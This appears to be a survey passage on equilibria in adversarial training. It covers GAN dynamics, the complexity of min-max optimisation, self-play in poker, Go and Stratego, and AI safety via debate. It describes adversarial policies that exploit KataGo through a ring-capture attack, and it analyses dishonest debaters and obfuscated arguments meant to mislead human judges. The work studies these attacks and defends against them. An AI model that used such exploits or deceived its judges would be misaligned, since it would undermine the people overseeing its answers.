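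Gradient training may not reach the best sequential solution even when the maximiser learns very fast. In another of their examples, f = 0.2xy − cos y, where the minimiser picks x between −1 and 1 and the maximiser picks y between −2π and 2π. The minimiser's best choice is x = 0, which limits the maximiser to 1, reached at y = π or y = −π. At y = π, the slope in x is positive, so gradient descent lowers x. In the sequential game, the maximiser would now jump to near −π. Small steps can't make that jump, so training ends at x = −1 with y near 2.9. There f is about 0.39, but the maximiser's best reply to x = −1 would give about 1.65. A discriminator that has specialised in one kind of fake could similarly miss another kind.

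### What trained GANs look like

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) checked whether training real GANs produces rotation like that in the xy game. They trained GANs with the non-saturating loss and with a Wasserstein loss that penalises the discriminator's slope. The data were points from a mixture of two normal distributions, handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

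Near a point where both gradients are zero, training is approximately a linear system, and its eigenvalues describe the motion. In Berard and colleagues' sign convention, a positive real part means that the weights move towards the point, and a nonzero imaginary part means that they rotate around it. The xy game has eigenvalues i and −i, so its motion is pure rotation. When a single network minimises a single loss, the eigenvalues are always real, so this rotation can't occur. All the GANs had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts. For most, all the measured eigenvalues had positive real parts, so the points were stable. One exception was unstable but performed about as well as the stable ones.

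A second measurement needed only gradients. Berard and colleagues drew a straight line from the initial weights to the best weights found in training, and measured the angle between this line and the gradients along it. Near the best weights, they saw the pattern expected from a mixture of attraction and rotation.

Berard and colleagues then looked at each player separately. In every case, the generator's loss curved downwards in some directions, so the generator could have lowered its loss by moving while the discriminator stayed fixed. Training had found stable points that were not local Nash equilibria. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, the discriminator could also have improved alone. The models still scored well. The team computed only the largest eigenvalues, but one clearly negative curvature is enough to rule out a local Nash equilibrium.

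A point that the generator would leave if the discriminator were fixed can still be stable, because the discriminator reacts. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle, which rolls off if the saddle is still but can stay at the centre if the saddle turns fast enough. A simpler example is the origin of f = −3x² + 4xy − y², where x is chosen to minimise f and y to maximise it. If y were fixed, x would move away from the origin, but it stays there if y reacts quickly enough.

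The reverse can also happen in general-sum games, which include GANs with the non-saturating loss. In a zero-sum game, gradient descent-ascent with small enough steps converges to a strict local Nash equilibrium if it starts nearby. Now suppose two players minimise the losses

L₁ = θ²/2 + θφ/2 and L₂ = φ²/4 + 2θφ,

where player 1 controls θ and player 2 controls φ. The origin is a Nash equilibrium, but gradient training moves away from it. Player 1's best reply to φ is −φ/2 and player 2's best reply to θ is −4θ, so each round of replies doubles θ. Small gradient steps grow more slowly but have the same problem.

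The remedies for rotation helped somewhat. On the mixture of normal distributions, ordinary gradient descent was unstable, while the extragradient method brought the gradients close to zero. On images, Berard and colleagues found that adding extragradient steps to Adam, a standard training algorithm, slightly improved the Inception score. Adam alone sometimes ended at unstable points.

### The proximal duality gap

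Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, found the same pattern in a different type of GAN. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data), until it produced good images, and then trained only the generator. Its loss fell and the images got worse, as in Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments. The curvature of the generator's loss was again positive in some directions and negative in others.

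The duality gap can mislead anyone who uses it to monitor training, because it stays positive at a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium, even if the images are excellent. Sidheekh and colleagues replaced it with a proximal duality gap, based on Farnia and Ozdaglar's proximal equilibrium. The proximal version lets the discriminator adjust to the generator's change, with a penalty of λ times the squared size of the adjustment.

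In the example f = −3x² + 4xy − y², let x range from −1 to 1 and y from −2 to 2. The ordinary duality gap at the origin is 3, because the minimiser can lower f from 0 to −3 if y stays fixed. If y can adjust, with a penalty of λ times the squared distance it moves, the minimiser can lower the penalised objective only if 4/(1 + λ) is less than 3. The proximal gap is therefore zero for every λ up to 1/3.

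In the experiments, λ was 0.1 and the discriminator had 20 steps to adjust. Sidheekh and colleagues compared both gaps with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. A good monitor should therefore have a high positive correlation with it during training. For a Wasserstein GAN, the correlations were:

| Data | Duality gap and FID | Proximal duality gap and FID |
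|---|---|---|
| **Handwritten digits** | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| **CIFAR-10** | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| **Photographs of faces** | 0.26 | 0.70 |

The proximal gap also settled close to zero. However, the researchers estimated both gaps by gradient training, which can miss an improvement, so a small estimate doesn't prove that training reached a proximal equilibrium. When they increased λ for the finished models, the gap for digits stayed small until λ reached about 10,000, while the gap for the other two collections rose sharply once λ passed about 10. The GAN for digits was apparently much closer to a Nash equilibrium than the other two.

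They also proved that the proximal gap is at least the distance between the real and generated data minus the smallest distance that any available generator could achieve. A gap of zero therefore means that the generator is as close to the data as its design allows, under whichever distance the GAN minimises.

These measurements suggest that Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for engineers who only want a good generator. A generator can produce good images without being in equilibrium, and lowering its loss against the current discriminator can make the images worse. The sequential solution is a better target because it minimises the distance to the data, but neither study shows that training found it. A generator loss that curves downwards is consistent with a local minimax point, but Berard and colleagues did not compute the corrected curvature that would confirm one. Training at a fixed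 speed ratio can also settle at other points.

A faster discriminator does not always help in practice. Sidheekh and colleagues varied the number of discriminator updates per generator update in a Wasserstein GAN trained on digits. The images got worse as the number increased, and training diverged as it approached ten. The theorem about a fast maximiser assumes very small steps and a start near the solution, and this experiment probably met neither condition.

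### Why ordinary minimisation is easier

Suppose a single network minimises a function g whose gradient changes no faster than its input. A gradient step of size 1 then lowers g by at least half the squared length of the gradient. While the gradient is longer than ε, each step lowers g by more than ε²/2, which can happen at most 2/ε² times if the values of g span a range of at most 1. For ε = 0.01, gradient descent therefore reaches an approximately stationary point within 20,000 steps, however many parameters the network has.

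Gradient descent-ascent has no quantity that steadily decreases. The minimiser lowers f and the maximiser raises it again, and in the game f(x, y) = xy they can do this forever. For many years, it was unknown whether a better method could find an approximate first-order equilibrium with about as little computation as minimisation needs.

The difficulty of finding a solution depends on the shape of the objective f. If f is convex in x and concave in y, efficient methods find even a global solution. If f is concave in y but not convex in x, the number of gradient queries still grows only polynomially in 1/ε and the number of parameters. The problem is hard when f is neither convex in x nor concave in y, which is usually the case with neural networks.

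### The class PPAD

Computer scientists use a class of search problems called PPAD to describe the difficulty. The standard example is a puzzle about a huge network of one-way streets. Each junction has at most one street in and one street out, so the streets form separate lines and loops. You are given a junction where a line starts and must find any other junction where a line starts or ends. There must be one, because the given line has to end somewhere.

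The problem is hard because the map can be huge. It is given as two short programs that return the next and the previous junction, rather than as a drawing. With 100-bit names there can be 2¹⁰⁰ junctions, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. No known method always does much better than following the line.

PPAD contains every search problem that a computer can efficiently translate into this puzzle. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for it would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently. Most researchers believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player general-sum game is PPAD-hard, while linear programming solves finite zero-sum games efficiently.

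Finding an approximate first-order equilibrium belongs to PPAD, since Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists. Ordinary minimisation is also a fixed-point problem, but with the added structure that the objective falls at every step. The question was whether min-max problems are as hard as the hardest problems in PPAD.

### From linked to independent constraints

Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis gave a partial answer in 2021. They proved that the problem is PPAD-hard and that any method needs exponentially many queries, but only when the constraints make the allowed values of y depend on x.

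Later versions of the proof show why this helps. They use the objective F(x) · (x − y), where F assigns a direction to every point, and require x and y to stay close together. The minimiser's slope is then approximately F(x) and the maximiser's is −F(x), so gradient descent-ascent moves both in the direction −F(x). They can stop only where F allows no further move, and for a suitable F such points are as hard to find as the end of a line in the street puzzle.

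A generator's allowed weights do not normally depend on the discriminator's, so the result did not cover ordinary GANs. The result also depended on the linked constraints, because its proof works even for objectives that are concave in y, and those are tractable when the constraints are independent.

In 2025, Anagnostides and colleagues proved a hardness result for games without constraints linking the players' choices. They showed that when swapping the players reverses the sign of the objective, f(x, y) = −f(y, x), finding an approximate first-order equilibrium with x = y is PPAD-hard. If both players in such a game start at the same point and run the same algorithm, they always stay equal. An algorithm run this way therefore can't always reach a first-order equilibrium efficiently, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. The result did not rule out algorithms that treat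 the players differently.

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that min-max optimization is PPAD-hard when each player's constraints are independent of the other's, without requiring the players' strategies to be equal (x = y). Earlier hardness proofs for Nash equilibrium make one player imitate the other. This approach fails in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by being close, the other gains by moving away.

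The objective combines two PPAD-hard problems. It represents each signal in a logic circuit by the distance between some of the minimiser's variables, x, and the corresponding variables of the maximiser, y. A large distance stands for one and a small distance for zero. If all the gates work correctly, the equilibrium solves the first problem, which is about the circuit. A gate can fail only if x and y are close where they should be far apart, and then their common position solves the second problem. Finding an equilibrium therefore solves one of the two problems.

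This proof still depends on the belief that PPAD problems are hard. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves a hardness result without that assumption. The result covers methods that learn about f only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points, which is how engineers train neural networks. For some smooth objectives, any such method needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with a power of the number of parameters. This holds even if the required accuracy tightens only slowly as parameters are added, and even if the method can do unlimited computation between queries.

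In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that min-max optimization is PPAD-hard even for polynomials of degree two in which no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms. The hardness comes from interactions among many variables. The functions xy and −3x² + 4xy − y² are also quadratic, but they have only two variables and are easy to solve. Linear objectives are easy, so two is the lowest degree at which the problem can be hard.

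### One variable per player

All these proofs use many variables. In October, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) covered games in which each player controls a single number between 0 and 1. It proved hardness for a smaller class, CLS, which contains the problems in PPAD that a computer can also solve by repeatedly improving some score. In the street puzzle, this is a map on which every street leads uphill. CLS-hardness is weaker evidence that a problem is hard than PPAD-hardness, though researchers don't expect efficient methods for CLS either.

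With so few variables, a method counts as efficient only if each additional decimal place of accuracy takes just a few more steps, as it does when repeated halving is used to find the root of an equation. Checking a fine grid of points always finds an approximate solution for a smooth function, but the number of points grows roughly like 1/ε². Kalavasis and colleagues showed that no deterministic method based on values and gradients can be efficient in this sense for every smooth objective. The number of queries must grow at least like 1/√ε, so the minimum rises tenfold for every two additional decimal places. This lower bound is still far below the number of queries the grid search uses.

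### What worst-case hardness means for training

These theorems also limit what we can expect from stronger solution concepts. In the settings they cover, every Nash equilibrium, local Nash equilibrium and local minimax point is also a first-order equilibrium. The stronger kinds may not exist, so a method that found one whenever it existed would still not be a general method for finding first-order equilibria. But on objectives where first-order equilibria are hard to find, it would either find nothing or solve that hard problem.

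Bernasconi and Castiglioni present their result as a more fundamental reason why GANs are difficult to train, but their proof shows only that some objectives are hard. They built those objectives from logic circuits, and nobody has shown that the objectives of image generators resemble them. Most of the GANs that Berard and colleagues examined ended near a stable point with small gradients. For those networks, the measured rotation explains unstable training more directly than the hardness result does.

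The results rule out a guarantee like the one for minimisation, where smoothness alone ensures that training reaches an approximately stationary point in a reasonable number of steps. A proof that adversarial training converges quickly has to assume more than smoothness, such as an objective that is concave in the maximiser's parameters, or a starting point close enough to a locally attracting solution.

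## Self-play in poker, Go and Stratego, 2015 to 2026

The two-player versions of poker, Go and Stratego are finite zero-sum games, so each has a value and equilibrium strategies that guarantee it. But the games are far too large for a computer to list every pure strategy. Programs usually learn them by self-play, training against copies of themselves or against opponents that are learning at the same time. Some of these programs now beat the best human players, but those wins don't measure how close their strategies are to equilibrium.

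### Exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy is how much a best-replying opponent can gain against it beyond the value of the game. If the value is v, the exploitability of player 1's strategy α is

expl(α) = v − min_β U(α, β),

and that of player 2's strategy β is max_α U(α, β) − v. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the strategy guarantees the value.

The game's value is about 58.2%. A filter that always inspects links has a worst case of 40%, so its exploitability is about 18.2 percentage points. A filter that tosses a fair coin has a worst case of 50%, so its exploitability is about 8.2 points.

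Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a version that averages over the two players:

expl(α, β) = ½ · [max_α′ U(α′, β) − min_β′ U(α, β′)].

This is half the duality gap, so we can compute it without knowing the game's value. Suppose the filter always inspects links and the spammer tosses a fair coin. The best reply to the coin catches 60%, and always inspecting links catches 40% in the worst case. The gap is 20 points, so the average is 10.

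Both formulas require exact best replies. Training an opponent and measuring how well it does gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

### Poker, where the best reply can be computed

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially weakly solved" it. A weak solution is a strategy that secures the game's value from the start of the game. They wrote "essentially" because their strategy falls short of that value by a negligible amount.

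The game has over 10¹⁴ information sets. An information set is a decision as the player sees it, with the player's own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far, but not the opponent's cards. Multiplicative weights would need a weight for every contingent plan. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, instead keeps one running total for each action at each information set:

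1. Two copies of the program start with equal probabilities for all actions.
2. At each information set, the program works out how much more each action would have earned than the current mixture. It weights this difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to that situation.
3. It adds the result to the action's running total.
4. In the next round, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring actions with negative totals.

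A player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of these local regrets, so if they all become small on average, the averaged strategies approach an equilibrium.

Bowling and colleagues used a variant called CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero after every round. In the spam game, suppose the spammer uses words for 1,000 rounds and then switches to links. Without the reset, the filter's total for inspecting links has fallen to about −500 by the switch (with the catch rate measured from 0 to 1), and it takes 833 rounds to become positive again. With the reset, the filter inspects links with a probability of 71% after one round and 100% after two.

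The poker program Cepheus trained on 4,800 processors for 68 days, according to *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015). *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) gives Cepheus's final exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent would win from it, as 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

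The dealer's advantage in poker is about 0.1 big blinds per hand, according to course slides from Swarthmore College. This advantage is about a hundred times the program's exploitability, so the remaining error is too small to cast doubt on it.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can compute an exact best reply to a Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues instead trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and it uses this network to search ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

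KataGo seemed likely to be hard to exploit because it had trained against itself in a zero-sum game, where idealised forms of self-play, such as fictitious play, converge to equilibrium. Self-play should also have exposed any weakness that was easy to find.

Wang and colleagues trained their opponents as follows:

1. The opponent starts with random weights and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, so it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
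2. When the opponent searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can run this network on any position but has no access to the weights.
3. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo, and eventually to versions that search more.

The first successful opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while the outcome was still open, the same opponent lost all 1,000 games.

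They repeated the training against this defended version and got a different attack. The new opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training this opponent took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

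If both sides play each colour equally often, the value of Go is a 50% win rate by symmetry. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo therefore means that its exploitability at that setting was at least 47.3 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

Yet the opponent plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the attack from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

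### Defences against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old opponent won none of its 50 games against a new version of KataGo searching only 32 visits per move. After further training against the versions trained to resist the attack, the opponent used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 visits per move.

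Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest attack and training a new attack on the result, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, in case the old design had caused the weakness. They then trained new opponents against each:

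| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Training on ring positions, December 2023** | 4,096 | 65% |
| **Training on ring positions, May 2024** | 65,536 | 56% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | 512 | 81% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | 65,536 | 42% |
| **Transformer network** | 65,536 | 78% |

Different opponents carried out the two attacks on the nine-round defence. The one that won 81% of games took less than 5% as much computation to train as the defended program, but it won only 4% when the program had 4,096 visits. More search and more adversarial training therefore made attacks harder but did not prevent them.

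All the opponents in the table used some form of the ring attack. Another opponent found a new weakness in the December 2023 version. It got KataGo to give away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then prevented KataGo from recapturing.

During the nine rounds, each defended program usually beat all the earlier attackers, so it had not lost its defences against old attacks. But it did not generalise from one kind of ring to another, although people find the differences minor. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster attack methods might allow training on enough attacks to protect against the rest.

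### Why win rates can mislead

A win rate is an average over the opponents a player meets, while exploitability depends on the worst possible opponent. Suppose nine out of ten spam messages currently hide their trick in the links. A filter that always inspects links catches 76% of the spam, compared with 58.2% for the equilibrium filter, but it is much more exploitable.

Results within self-play are even less informative, because in a symmetric game any strategy, perfect or terrible, wins half the time against a copy of itself. KataGo's long record against other strong players did show that it was good at ordinary Go. But those opponents had not tried the moves that lead to the ring attack, and self-play had done little to train KataGo to answer them.

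The Go results show that a program can be stronger than every human in normal play and still be far from equilibrium. They don't show that self-play fails in every game, or that KataGo's search and network could never play well enough.

### Regularised self-play in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where the opposing pieces are, but learn a piece's identity only when it meets one of their own. There are about 10⁶⁶ possible starting arrangements per player, whereas a pair of poker players can have only about 1,000 combinations of private cards.

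Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DeepNash, a program from the AI company DeepMind. Ordinary learning rules can circle an equilibrium forever, so DeepNash changes the game in a way that makes learning settle. The method, regularised Nash dynamics, repeats three steps:

1. **Change the rewards.** Choose a reference strategy ρ for each player. If the players use strategies π₁ and π₂ and draw actions a₁ and a₂, player 1's reward becomes

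   r₁(a₁, a₂) − η ln(π₁(a₁)/ρ₁(a₁)) + η ln(π₂(a₂)/ρ₂(a₂)),

   where η > 0 sets the strength of the change. A player pays for choosing an action more often than its reference does, and the opponent receives the payment. The new game is therefore still zero-sum.

2. **Learn until play settles.** Let Q(a) be the average changed reward from action a. The probability of a changes at the rate

   π(a) · [Q(a) − Σ π(b)Q(b)],

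   so actions that do better than average become more common. In the changed game, a measure of the distance from a single fixed point keeps falling until play reaches that point.

3. **Replace the reference.** The fixed point is not usually an equilibrium of the original game, because the payments still affect it. Use it as the new reference and return to step 1.

If the fixed point is the same as the reference, the payments are zero and the players are in equilibrium in the original game. Perolat and colleagues cite a proof that the sequence of fixed points converges to such an equilibrium. In the spam game, with η = 0.2 and even odds as the first reference, the fixed points are:

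| Fixed point | Filter inspects words | Spammer uses words |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 39% | 46% |
| **Second** | 34% | 50% |
| **Third** | 33% | 54% |
| **Fourth** | 35% | 56% |
| **Fifth** | 37% | 56% |
| **Equilibrium** | 36% | 55% |

The spammer's first step is in the wrong direction, but the pair gets closer to equilibrium each time. The payments have much the same effect as the penalty that damped the rotation in the game xy.

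DeepNash applies these steps to a neural network that chooses both the starting arrangement and the moves, without searching ahead. Training can't reach an exact fixed point in practice, so DeepNash replaces the reference after a fixed number of learning steps. Further training and a filter during play remove unlikely actions, many of which are mistakes.

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego. This put it third in both the platform's 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won over 97% of games against earlier Stratego programs.

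The proof that DeepNash converges to a Nash equilibrium covers exact versions of the three steps, which the neural network only approximates. Perolat and colleagues note that computing a best reply is intractable in Stratego, so they could not measure how close the approximation was. DeepMind (2022) nonetheless stated that DeepNash's play converges to an equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit. The games on Gravon show that DeepNash played at the level of human experts, but they do not establish either of those claims.

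### Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that played well above that level and cost a few thousand dollars to train. *Nature* published the research on 30 September 2026, according to Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026). Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Unlike DeepNash, it searches before it moves. A second network estimates what the hidden pieces are, so the search can concentrate on plausible arrangements.

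Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. If the two were equally strong, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games in only about one match in 3,900, so luck is a poor explanation for the result.

The match was also a limited test of exploitability. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the program's strategy was fixed, and Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses throughout the series. He evidently found none he could use reliably. This is better evidence that the strategy is hard to exploit than the same score against 20 different players who each played one game.

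But the match can't give an upper bound on exploitability. With a win scored as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, Niemeijer averaged −0.7. A best reply would average at least 0 if the two sides have equal chances, so his play was far from a best reply and is little evidence of how well one would do. Twenty games are also very few for finding an unusual attack. Many players had studied KataGo, which had been public since 2019, before a trained opponent found the ring attack. A comparable test for Ataraxos would train an opponent over a very large number of games against a frozen copy.

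### Specialised and generic methods compared

Many researchers believed that games with hidden information require learning methods designed to find equilibria. Rudolph and colleagues tested this belief in five games that were small enough to calculate exploitability exactly but much larger than the usual test games. One was liar's dice, in which players bluff about hidden dice. The other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex on a three-by-three board, where players can't see each other's moves. Each game has about 6 million to 27 million information sets.

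They compared seven methods:

- Four specialised methods: NFSP, based on fictitious play; PSRO, which repeatedly adds best replies to a growing set of strategies; ESCHER, based on CFR; and R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash.
- Three generic policy gradient methods: PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). These adjust a network to make actions more likely if they lead to better results, limit the size of each change, and reward the network for keeping some randomness.

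Rudolph and colleagues first tried 50 settings for each method in each game, with three runs per setting. They then ran each of the best five settings ten more times with new random seeds. This came to 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

None of the specialised methods outperformed the generic ones. NFSP and R-NaD came close to them or equalled them in a few cases, PSRO did well only occasionally, and ESCHER was never competitive. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking. On a scale from −1 to 1, MMD averaged between 0.09 and 0.30 against NFSP, depending on the game, while no generic method beat another by more than 0.03.

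The generic methods are closer to DeepNash's than their name suggests. Rewarding randomness has a similar effect to penalising a player for departing from a reference strategy that gives every action the same probability. This reference stays fixed, whereas DeepNash updates its own. In the spam game, a fixed even-odds reference with η = 0.2 would leave the players at the first fixed point in the table, where their average exploitability is 2.4 points. A smaller η would bring them closer to equilibrium. The result therefore supports regularised self-play more than ordinary self-play.

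There are reasons for caution about the ranking. Four of the five games are similar, and the study tested only one version each of the methods based on fictitious play, best replies and CFR. Preliminary tests suggested that all the methods would have kept improving after 10 million steps. Samuel Sokota, one of the researchers, had helped to develop MMD. The team acknowledged that readers should scrutinise how it tuned the methods it expected to lose, and it published its code and all the tuning results.

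The generic approach has also worked in a much larger game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using plain policy gradient self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. These scores measure its strength against people, but not how often it would lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

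## Language models trained as opponents, 2018 to 2026

Language models that train against each other need a judge, either a person or another model, to score what they write, whereas in poker, Go and Stratego the rules determine the winner. If the game is zero-sum, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average score, but this helps engineers only if the judge scores what they care about. Researchers have applied equilibrium concepts to debates about hard questions, to learning from human preferences, and to training models to resist attacks.

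### Debate before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two models argue about questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly:

1. Both models see the question, and each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
2. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the debate and picks the winner.

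Each model maximises its probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum. After training, engineers can skip the debate and use the answer from step 1.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this claim is true, both models will try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium. They do not prove that this follows, and they say that the claim itself has to be tested for each setting.

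In a simplified version of the game, the equilibrium depends on how often the judge picks an honest debater over a liar. Suppose each debater can only be honest or lie, and two debaters who make the same choice each win half the time. If an honest debater beats a liar 70% of the time, honesty is the better choice against either opponent, and the only equilibrium is for both to be honest. If an honest debater beats a liar only 40% of the time, the only equilibrium is for both to lie. The value of the game is 50% in both cases, so we can't tell from the models' win rates which equilibrium they have reached.

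Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play optimally and a fast algorithm replaces the human judge, a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose one debater states how many prime numbers there are below about a billion. It must also split that total between the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. After 30 such steps only one number is left, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

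Their experiment used handwritten digits. The judge was a network that saw only a few pixels of each image, while the two players saw all of it. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the debates. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

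The liar had to name its false digit at the start. Without this rule, the honest player's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. The researchers decided in advance which player would lie, and both players chose pixels by tree search instead of learning. The experiment therefore measured how well an honest player does against a strong liar, not whether two learners would become honest. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later did train the debaters and found that this made the judge more accurate, but that does not show that the debaters were in equilibrium.

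### Arguments too large to check

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent has to know which half of the range contains the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called these obfuscated arguments.

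A standard example uses the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that this number is not prime but does not find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater can use the test to show that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, it would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If one claim in ten is false at each of six levels, an honest debater that guesses will reach the error in only one debate in a million.

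The judge can't reject an argument for being long, because a correct argument may be long, and a dishonest opponent can always insist that it contains an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a debate only if random checking would probably have exposed a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it would take many errors to overturn its conclusion.

This is consistent with the 2018 theorem, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. If debaters can use only strategies that a real model can compute, the payoffs stay the same, but the honest debater may lose its winning strategy and the equilibria can change. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gave rules under which the honest side has the higher expected payoff even with limited computation. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people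 can check, which gives up the main advantage of a short debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the debates short by giving the two models different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely each possible answer is to be correct.
2. The prover breaks its argument into subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them.
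3. The prover picks one subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It can also decline to bet.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

The prover gains points if the estimator's later probabilities, or the person's final judgement, differ from the earlier estimate in the direction the prover bet on, and loses points if they differ in the other direction. It also earns a small reward at the start if the estimator's first estimate favours its answer. The estimator's payoff is the negative of the prover's.

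Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims that must all be true for its conclusion to hold, and neither model knows which one is false. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true, which is consistent with rejecting the conclusion. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, for an average of zero. The estimator no longer has to find the error, so the prover gains nothing by hiding it.

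The solution concept is a leader-follower equilibrium with the prover as leader. The order matters because the proof constructs the estimator for a fixed prover. The construction corrects the estimates each time it finds a useful way for the prover to tell them from the truth, and stops when none is left. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε over the distribution of questions, where ε depends on how often the theorem's two assumptions fail.

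One assumption is that some available prover can answer the question and every subclaim in its argument. The other is that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so is stable with ρ = 4. In a proof with ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because an error in any step overturns the result.

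The honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks as ρ and the number of rounds grow. With five rounds and ρ = 2, the training signal appears after on the order of 32 debates, compared with on the order of 100,000 for random checking of ten subclaims per round. This advantage disappears at ρ = 10.

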